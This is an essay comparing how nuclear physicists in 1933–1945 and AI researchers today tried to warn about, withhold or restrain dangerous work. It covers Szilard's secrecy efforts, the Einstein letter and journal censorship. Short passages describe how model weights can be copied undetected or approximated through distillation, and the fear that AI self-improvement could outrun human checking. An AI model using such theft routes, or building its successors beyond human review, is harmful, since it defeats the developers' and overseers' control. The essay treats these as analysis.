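# Warnings and Voluntary Restraint by Insider Scientists: Nuclear Physics and AI Research Compared

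## The two technologies and the means open to insiders

An insider warning is a statement that a technology is dangerous, made by people who work on it or recently did. Voluntary restraint means holding back research, publication, training or release without being legally required to. Nuclear physicists tried both between 1939 and 1945. They understood atomic weapons before governments did, and they tried first to keep their results out of print, then to advise political leaders, then to petition against using the bomb. Most of these attempts failed. After the war, many of the same scientists campaigned for civilian and international control of atomic energy, and many later lost their role in policymaking.

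AI researchers have followed a course partly similar to that of nuclear physicists. Since 2015 they have issued statements about risk and letters calling for a pause, and some of their employers have withheld models. In 2026 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow their field. But the two technologies differ in what it takes to copy them and in who owns them, and both differences affect what a worried insider can do.

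### Fission and the two bomb materials

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may break into two lighter ones and release a large amount of energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner in Sweden and Otto Frisch in Denmark, discovered this in December 1938. In the spring of 1939, groups in New York and Paris published the finding that each fission also releases two or three neutrons. This made fission dangerous because these neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, in a process called a chain reaction.

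In *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth listed four things that can happen to a neutron in uranium. It can escape, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause another fission. A chain reaction sustains itself if fission produces more surplus neutrons than the other three processes remove. A larger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through escape, because neutrons escape through the surface while fission occurs throughout the volume, and a larger lump has less surface relative to its volume. The critical size is the size at which neutron gains and losses balance. In 1940, physicists usually guessed that a bomb would need between one and one hundred kilograms of the right kind of uranium, but they could not rule out that the amount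 needed would be too large to be practical.

Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus fast, but slow ones are much better at causing fission in natural uranium. As they slow down, they pass through a range of speeds at which most of the uranium tends to absorb them without splitting. Physicists therefore mix the uranium with a moderator, a material whose nuclei slow the neutrons through collisions before they reach uranium again. A moderator must be light, because a neutron loses the most energy when it hits something near its own mass, and it must not absorb neutrons itself. Graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen, were among the main candidates. A team in Chicago used graphite to achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2, 1942. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a US government history, their pile held 400 tons of graphite,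 six tons of uranium metal and 50 tons of uranium oxide.

Such a pile could not be used as a bomb, because a bomb's reaction has to build up extremely rapidly, before the material flies apart. That requires fast neutrons and a concentrated supply of a material whose nuclei they can split, and two materials are suitable.

The first is uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are isotopes, forms of one element that differ in mass, and because they are chemically identical, no chemical process will separate them. Engineers had to exploit the small difference in mass, and in 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale.

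The second is plutonium, which is made in a reactor. Uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two. This separation is easier, but someone must first build a working reactor with uranium and graphite so pure that many impurities may not exceed a few parts per million.

If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the energy released would equal that of about 20,000 short tons of TNT, according to Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Smyth also recorded that by the end of 1941, the general view in the American program was that either uranium-235 or plutonium would very probably make a bomb.

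Early research into nuclear fission cost far less than building the bomb. In 1940 the physicists estimated that it would take a year and $100,000 to find out whether a graphite reactor could work. The finished program cost nearly $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Over 80 percent of the money went on plants for the two bomb materials, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* article. A few scientists with laboratory equipment could therefore hold decisive results in 1939 and 1940, but they had much less leverage once the main problem was building factories. Even early on, there was no single secret to keep. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), lists separate discoveries behind the bomb, made in several countries, some of which were already in print before anyone tried to withhold the rest.

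### How companies train a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Like other modern models, it is a neural network, a program that passes information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets these weights, which no programmer writes by hand.

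In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the network with selected examples and rewards for desirable answers, testing it as they go. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download.

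After training, most of what that money bought is contained in a file of numbers called weights. The research organization RAND (2024) focused on protecting the weights for this reason. Reproducing them requires the data, the chips and the methods, but a thief who copies them needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

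A stolen bomb design is worth far less to a thief than stolen model weights. Someone who had the drawings of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945 would still have had to separate the uranium-235, which was most of the work. Stolen weights are more like stolen uranium-235, except that the owner still has a copy. The trade publication SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can take weights without altering the original file, so nobody notices. A developer also cannot recall weights after publishing them.

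AI's counterpart to the bomb design is its architectures and training methods. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many employees need to know it. Weights fill terabytes, which makes theft easier to detect or block. A developer can also gain part of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the stronger one's answers. Distillation alone cannot produce a model that surpasses the best existing ones, but it helps other developers get closer to them.

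Restraint therefore has different effects in the two fields. A physicist who withheld a result could delay everyone who had not yet found it. A company that keeps its model's weights private prevents others from using that model, which has some value, but a rival with enough money and chips can train another.

### AI systems that do AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems. In its full form, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Several recent warnings are based on the fear that progress would then run faster than people could check it, and that any fault in one model's behavior could pass to the next and grow.

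*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark warn that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over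 cleanly to full-scale models.

People still chose which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up. There is little evidence on whether machines are getting closer to matching people at this. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's move 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But at moments where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

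All these figures are the company's own. They show a large speed-up of work under human direction, but not a system that could take over that direction. Recursive self-improvement can be compared to a chain reaction because the output of each round drives the next. But Smyth could state the condition for a chain reaction, and physicists could measure the quantities in it, while Favaro and Clark give no such threshold for recursive self-improvement. They allow that the trend may level off, or that a slow step, such as human review of code, may hold back the rest of the process.

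### Who controlled each technology

In the nuclear case, control passed to a wartime government. The US Army took over the fission project in September 1942, and that December President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants. The state owned the plants and their product and controlled access to information about the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the physicist Leo Szilard under surveillance throughout the war. Frontier AI, by contrast, belongs to competing companies. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, in the same week that it called for an option to pause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that managing AI risk was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. Governments can still intervene. In June 2026, according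 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A Manhattan Project scientist who wanted a different policy had to convince one authority, whereas an AI researcher has to convince several rival companies or a government with power over them. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single company would mainly change which company is ahead.

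### Five things an insider can do

The attempts in both histories fall into five kinds.

- Withhold knowledge. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how a nuclear reactor might work and asked the journal *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice.
- Advise in private. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr personally urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to share nuclear technology with other nations.
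- Petition from inside. In 1945 scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, the part of the Manhattan Project that had built the first reactor, addressed a petition about the bomb to the president.
- Campaign in public. Anthropic's article of June 2026 told anyone who cared to read it that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI.
- Refuse, or leave. The physicist Nina Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, wrote that she had refused all her adult life to work on projects associated with nuclear weapons.

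The same person may try several of these means, but circumstances can rule some out. Wartime secrecy prevented anyone on the Manhattan Project from campaigning publicly. Withholding knowledge works only while others lack it. Refusal has the most force when the person is hard to replace, and few people in a project of 130,000 are. Automated research would weaken refusal further, because a company would need fewer of the employees who might refuse.

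Insiders also differ in how much control they have over the work. Szilard never directed the project he worked on. Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, and the head of an AI company who calls for restraint can partly deliver it himself. He may also have commercial reasons for calling for it.

### How to tell whether an insider had influence

Political scientists have long struggled to measure influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) adopts a definition of influence as a causal link between what someone wants and what happens. By this definition, a scientist who asked for a law that later passed had influence only if the request helped bring the law about. One common method is to trace a case from what the group wanted and did, through its access to decision-makers and their response, to the outcome. Four tests along these lines can be checked against the record.

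An insider's argument can have four kinds of effect. The first is access, meaning that the argument reached a person with the power to decide, in a meeting or in a document he read. Letters and minutes can often confirm whether this happened. The second is a change in the decision. Establishing this requires comparing what the decision-maker planned before with what he did after, and looking for other causes of any difference. The third is a change in law through a statute, regulation or treaty, which may bind people who never heard the original argument. The fourth is a change in public opinion, for which surveys taken before and after are the best evidence.

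Dür describes several ways to misjudge a group's influence. Activity is a poor guide to influence, since a group may lobby hard and achieve nothing, or do very little because officials have already given way in anticipation. A group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. An observer may give a group too much credit if the public already agreed with it. Testimony is also unreliable, because lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own importance, and officials like to say that nobody swayed them. The same caution applies to scientists' memoirs and companies' accounts of their own restraint.

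Access and effect are the easiest of these to confuse, because access is visible and flattering. Bohr had as much access as any scientist could hope for, but he did not have an effect. He put his case to both Roosevelt and Churchill, and Byers recounts that in 1944 the two leaders recorded his proposal in a joint memorandum and firmly rejected it. A group can also have an effect without access. Dür's example is European farm policy, where officials are likely to allow for the farm lobby's reaction before it has said anything. Effects can also outlast access, since an adviser may lose his post, security clearance or invitations while a law he helped to pass stays in force.

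## Physicists try to keep fission research secret, 1933 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He reasoned that if one neutron could make an atom give off two, the reaction would multiply and release enormous energy. He did not know which element would do this or how, and he spent about five years looking for the answer. From 1934 to 1940, he tried to limit who would learn of research on chain reactions.

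### A secret patent and a proposal to colleagues

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on his idea. Patents usually make an invention public, but British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and ask for secrecy. Szilard told officials there was a small but real chance of building explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs, and they agreed to keep the patent secret. Weart describes patenting as the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), however, the historian said he thought Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British authorities enough to fund the research, which they did not do.

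In 1935 Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted in the same letter that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They suspected he wanted the patent for money. They also thought secrecy did not belong in science, because a result that nobody may criticize is more likely to be wrong. Wellerstein told Grace that people who considered Szilard something of a crank in those years were perhaps right, since the patent assumed a nuclear process that no experiment had shown to exist.

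On December 21, 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. That month, Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin. When Szilard heard about it in January, he telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel the withdrawal.

### New York and Paris, January to March 1939

By then Szilard was unemployed and living in New York. He saw that a splitting uranium nucleus ought to release neutrons, and that enough of them would sustain a chain reaction. He wanted to reach the two physicists he thought most likely to have the same idea, Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. But he spent a week or more in bed with a cold and fever, and in the meantime Fermi raised the possibility at a private meeting in Washington.

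Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two men went to ask him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, about 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely event, while he took it to mean assuming the event would happen and taking precautions. Fermi also objected to secrecy because he believed scientists had a duty to publish.

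On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He added that nothing was settled and that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything, which made the letter easy to ignore. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the plan. In mid-March, *Nature* printed their finding that fission does release neutrons.

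The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source. On March 3 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after an afternoon's work. Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. On March 15, as they finished writing up, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. The next day the physicists sent their papers to *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay printing while they decided what to do.

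Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether to publish. Only Fermi wanted to, but he said he would accept the majority's view. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely. He also thought that if the Americans withheld their results, Joliot would eventually have to cooperate, because they could read his work while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

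### The agreement that nearly held

While Pegram was deciding, Szilard and his friends tried to recruit other physicists. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, knew Halban well, so on March 31 he and Szilard cabled Halban a specific proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain they would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The journal's date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, so authors could delay publication without losing credit.

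Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's journal to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Word reached the University of Illinois and probably Berkeley. The organizers brought in John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States. Bohr, who was visiting the country, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought secrecy might be impossible. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back any results.

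Only the French had not agreed. They answered in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already reported the Carnegie group's work on February 24. This was a misunderstanding, because the Carnegie physicists had seen delayed neutrons, which fragments of split nuclei give off seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. A second Science Service release had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result, and Weart thinks Joliot's team had very likely seen that release. Szilard cabled an explanation the next day and asked again whether the French would wait. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and wanted to publish.

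Joliot and his colleagues later recalled several other reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The team also wanted to be first, partly because they hoped to develop nuclear power and expected trouble raising money for it if others got the credit. The proposed agreement had no precedent, and as far as they knew it was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, so they did not believe that everyone would keep to it. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. They also doubted that secrecy would work, because copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why fission mattered.

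The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, since the results they wanted to publish were their own. This does not refute their argument, and Bohr, who had no discovery of his own at stake, shared their doubts. The French also had a technical reason to think that the danger was distant. Physicists in early 1939 pictured an atomic bomb as many tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating uranium-235 in quantity.

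Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, he did so partly because of another mistake. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. Rabi learned that Goldhaber knew and took this as proof that the results had leaked.

### What the published number implied

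*Physical Review* published the Columbia papers on April 15. On April 22 *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group had estimated about two, and the true average is about 2.5.

The difference matters because many neutrons never split another nucleus. If each fission releases an average of *v* neutrons, and a fraction *f* of them cause another fission, then each fission leads to *f* times *v* further fissions. The reaction grows if this product is greater than one, or equivalently if *f* is greater than 1/*v*. The last column of the table below shows how much *v* affects the result when 1,000 neutrons are followed through ten rounds, assuming for illustration that 45 percent of neutrons cause another fission.

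| Neutrons per fission (*v*) | Share that must cause another fission (1/*v*) | Neutrons after ten rounds, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Columbia's estimate) | 50% | about 350 |
| 2.5 (true value) | 40% | about 3,200 |
| 3.5 (middle of the French estimate) | 29% | about 94,000 |

The reaction in this example dies out with Columbia's figure but grows almost a hundredfold with the French one. The published French estimate therefore made a chain reaction look considerably easier to achieve than it was.

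Many physicists found the French paper convincing, and some wrote to their governments. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the authorities and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. By April 29, according to Ord, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the War Office followed immediately. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

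These countries would probably have started work anyway, though perhaps later. Ord notes that only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission, but that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each did so independently within about a week of hearing it. Silence in Paris could have delayed the warnings, but a German physicist could still have done the same experiment.

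### Why one refusal was enough

Such an agreement is fragile because it fails if any one group breaks silence. If *n* groups decide independently and each keeps silent with probability *p*, the chance that the secret holds is *p* to the power *n*. Szilard's plan involved about seven groups, counting the British laboratories as one: Columbia, the Carnegie Institution, Illinois, Berkeley, Copenhagen, Britain and Paris. If each was 90 percent likely to keep silent, the chance that all seven would do so was 48 percent. At 80 percent each, it was 21 percent. A 90 percent chance of keeping the secret would have required each group to be about 98.5 percent likely to keep silent. If the groups had to decide afresh about a second discovery, the chance of keeping both secret would fall from 48 percent to 23 percent.

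In fact, the groups influenced each other's decisions. The French wanted to publish partly because they expected others to, and Fermi wanted to publish as soon as the French had. This influence can quickly end an agreement, but it can also help one last, since a group that trusts the others has less reason to rush. The number of groups involved also depended on the experiment. Only Paris and Columbia were searching for the neutrons released at the moment of fission, and two groups that are each 90 percent reliable keep a secret 81 percent of the time. The plan was therefore less hopeless than it looks with seven groups, at least until someone outside it did the same work. AI developers face the same problem when they hold back a model that others could train, as OpenAI did when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

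### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard wanted to keep fission research from Germany, but he also wanted the United States to do more of it. In July 1939 his calculations made a reactor of uranium and graphite look very promising. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, to send a warning. Alexander Sachs, an economist with White House connections, advised them to approach the president instead. Szilard drafted long and short versions of a letter to Roosevelt, and Einstein signed the long one, dated August 2.

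Sachs did not deliver the letter to Roosevelt until October. Roosevelt then appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on October 21, an Army representative told the physicists that morale, not weapons, won wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite, but the money did not arrive until the following spring. Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

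Wellerstein told Grace he doubted that Einstein's letter, which popular histories often treat as the start of the Manhattan Project, had affected when or whether the bomb was built. The committee that the president set up in response to Szilard's warning did very little. By Wellerstein's account, the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, to take over the work from Briggs. Ord gives the letter somewhat more credit for securing government support, but he too describes the committee as badly run and poorly funded.

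In February 1940 Szilard sent *Physical Review* the paper on reactors that he asked it not to print. *The Intellectual Migration* shows that he also used the delay to press the government to act. He told Einstein that he would publish the paper unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action, and in March Einstein and Sachs passed this on to the White House. This led to another committee meeting on April 27. Briggs at first did not want Szilard and Fermi to attend, saying that the subject was secret.

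Szilard had also been asking Briggs for an official system of secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, because they gave up more than established scientists did. At the April meeting, the only response came from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, who suggested that the scientists censor themselves, as the government would not do it for them.

### Censorship through the journals, 1940

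After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans continued to publish, but Szilard was persuading them one at a time to stop. In late April 1940 he convinced Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof.

That spring Fermi and Anderson also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since 1939, made the same request, and Fermi agreed.

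In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for *Physical Review*. It predicted that a reactor would produce plutonium, then unknown, and that the new element could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easier route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilard told Turner that Szilard's own paper was secret, which implied an official secrecy system that did not exist. Turner asked the journal to delay his paper.

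Then, on June 15, *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reporting that they had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's process. McMillan and Abelson had not seen that their work was related to fission, and they had broken no promise by publishing it. Asking physicists individually to keep quiet could not prevent this kind of mistake, because an author has to recognize that a result is dangerous before he can decide to withhold it.

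Protests from scientists as far away as Britain strengthened a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun. Breit had long discussed secrecy with Szilard and Wigner, and he had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. After he argued there for censorship, the council set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of its work on uranium. Without waiting for instructions, he wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee mailed each paper out for comment, cleared the harmless ones for publication, and shared the rest with only a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

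Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. It succeeded partly because Breit needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. An author who disagreed, or who had missed the significance of his own work, still had to go through a journal. The promise to print original dates addressed the French concern about priority. Breit also had the standing that Szilard lacked in 1939, and the war had changed people's minds as German troops overran France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis."

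The system was still working when Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter. The group sent its findings to *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, according to the science review *Inference*.

### Did the silence mislead German scientists?

Weart's strongest example of the benefit of secrecy is Fermi's unpublished measurement of graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. The German project abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Weart argues that if Fermi had published, the Germans might have realized their mistake, and the course of the war might have changed.

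A comparison with Britain supports him. British researchers also measured graphite wrongly and discarded it, according to Ord, but the Americans later told them about the error, while the Germans had nobody to correct them.

But the German result was less of a mistake than it seems. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements. The absorption cross section, an area given here in millibarns, measures how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. Bothe and Jensen packed graphite bricks into a sphere, measured how far neutrons travelled through it, and calculated a cross section of 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. They attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself, but the true figure for carbon is about 3.2.

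They had missed boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it had escaped as gas when the graphite burned, a process nobody understood until the 1950s. A colleague who had looked for boron in graphite by another method had found none. Heisenberg later blamed air trapped between the bricks. Park and colleagues reject this because even 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption.

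Calculated with modern values, the neutron absorption cross section of the German graphite is 7.7 millibarns, while those of the American graphites that Fermi's team considered range from 4.1 to 5.5. Bothe was right that the graphite available to him was impractical, although he was wrong about carbon itself. The American advantage came mostly from a very pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite. Heating graphite to extreme temperatures removes many impurities but not boron, so manufacturers have to start with coke that contains little boron. Germany's supply of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and German manufacturers turned increasingly to coke made from coal.

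Fermi also had doubts about graphite. His tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, according to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), and the Americans found the purer coke only later that year. The Germans found out about the impurities within months of Bothe's experiment, when Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen measured the boron, though Bothe apparently never learned of his results directly.

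Fermi's number could still have helped the Germans, because Bothe would have learned from it that carbon itself was not the problem, and officials might then have looked harder for purer material. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that his company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager meant graphite from the high-temperature process, which would have left the boron in place. A small quantity would also not have been enough, because a reactor needed tons of graphite.

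There is also some evidence that publication would have made no difference. Ord reports that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the finding in *Physical Review* in 1940. The countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. The article on neptunium attracted just as little attention abroad. Soviet scientists recognized its importance only in 1943, after their spies had told them about plutonium. A paper by Fermi would probably have found more readers, but it is hard to argue that one unpublished number decided the outcome when a similar one was available in print.

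Withholding Turner's paper gained even less time against Germany, where scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, about two months after he did. But they had no neutron source strong enough to find any plutonium. They were also slow to discover that the best arrangement for a reactor was lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. Szilard had worked this out in July 1939, but the Germans did not try it until February 1945.

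In 2015, Katja Grace completed a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether his example held lessons for people worried about advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she judged that his efforts had probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked her conclusions. Still, hers seems a fair reading of the graphite evidence. In 1940 Szilard could not have known that German graphite was impure or that the German project would stall, and keeping Fermi's number secret had very little downside.

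### What the silence gave away

Secrecy had a drawback, because other scientists could see that it had begun. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and another Soviet physicist reported in *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits without being struck by a neutron. No American responded to this important discovery. Flerov also noticed that American physicists who had worked on fission were no longer publishing. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. Ord dates the Soviet realization to 1940 and is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided it. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work, so it is hard to say how much more the Soviets learned from the silence.

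The Americans acknowledged the censorship publicly. A short wartime item in TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications. It added that *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

Flerov's inference suggested to the Soviet government that American scientists thought a bomb was worth attempting, though it gave no design. Ord considers this one of the most valuable secrets. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on a weapon that might prove impossible, and evidence that a rival was trying to build one made the gamble look better.

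Szilard's campaign also had a lasting effect on who controlled the research. Wellerstein told Grace that he considered it Szilard's most important role, because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Individual scientists censored themselves at first, then journals took over, then civilian officials, and by 1943 the system had become military secrecy. Its founders expected it to be temporary, and some of them, including Szilard and Teller, later argued for open publication.

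Szilard soon felt the effects himself. In June 1940 he and Fermi went to Washington as members of a new technical committee on uranium, but Briggs announced that the committee would dissolve at the end of the meeting. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who were not long-standing American citizens. That November Szilard joined Columbia's payroll under a government contract, at $4,000 a year. Byers notes that Szilard never received clearance to go to Los Alamos, the Army laboratory where scientists later designed the bomb.

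## Scientists argue against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, 1944 to 1945

By the end of 1943, the censorship that physicists had begun among themselves was part of an Army security system. Scientists on the bomb project could discuss the bomb's use only with people who already knew the secret, and the Army expected them to go through its officers. Niels Bohr, who made the first serious attempt to raise the issue, bypassed the Army with the help of well-placed friends.

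### Bohr's proposal to Roosevelt and Churchill

In the autumn of 1943 Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to Sweden, and the British flew him to England. There the physicist James Chadwick told him about the factories being built in the United States. In lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was whether the bomb was really big enough. Oppenheimer took this to mean big enough to change the situation of the world.

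Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about controlling the new weapon before it was ready. The West would offer a share in scientific progress and in any industrial uses of atomic energy. In return, every country would have to be open about anything that might threaten the others. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reprints parts of the memoranda he wrote for the American and British governments. In July 1944 he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security." In March 1945 he also proposed international control of large technical enterprises, both military and industrial, and a standing committee of experts to recommend changes to the controls as techniques improved.

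He argued in the March memorandum that if the West waited until rival preparations were well advanced, its approach would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

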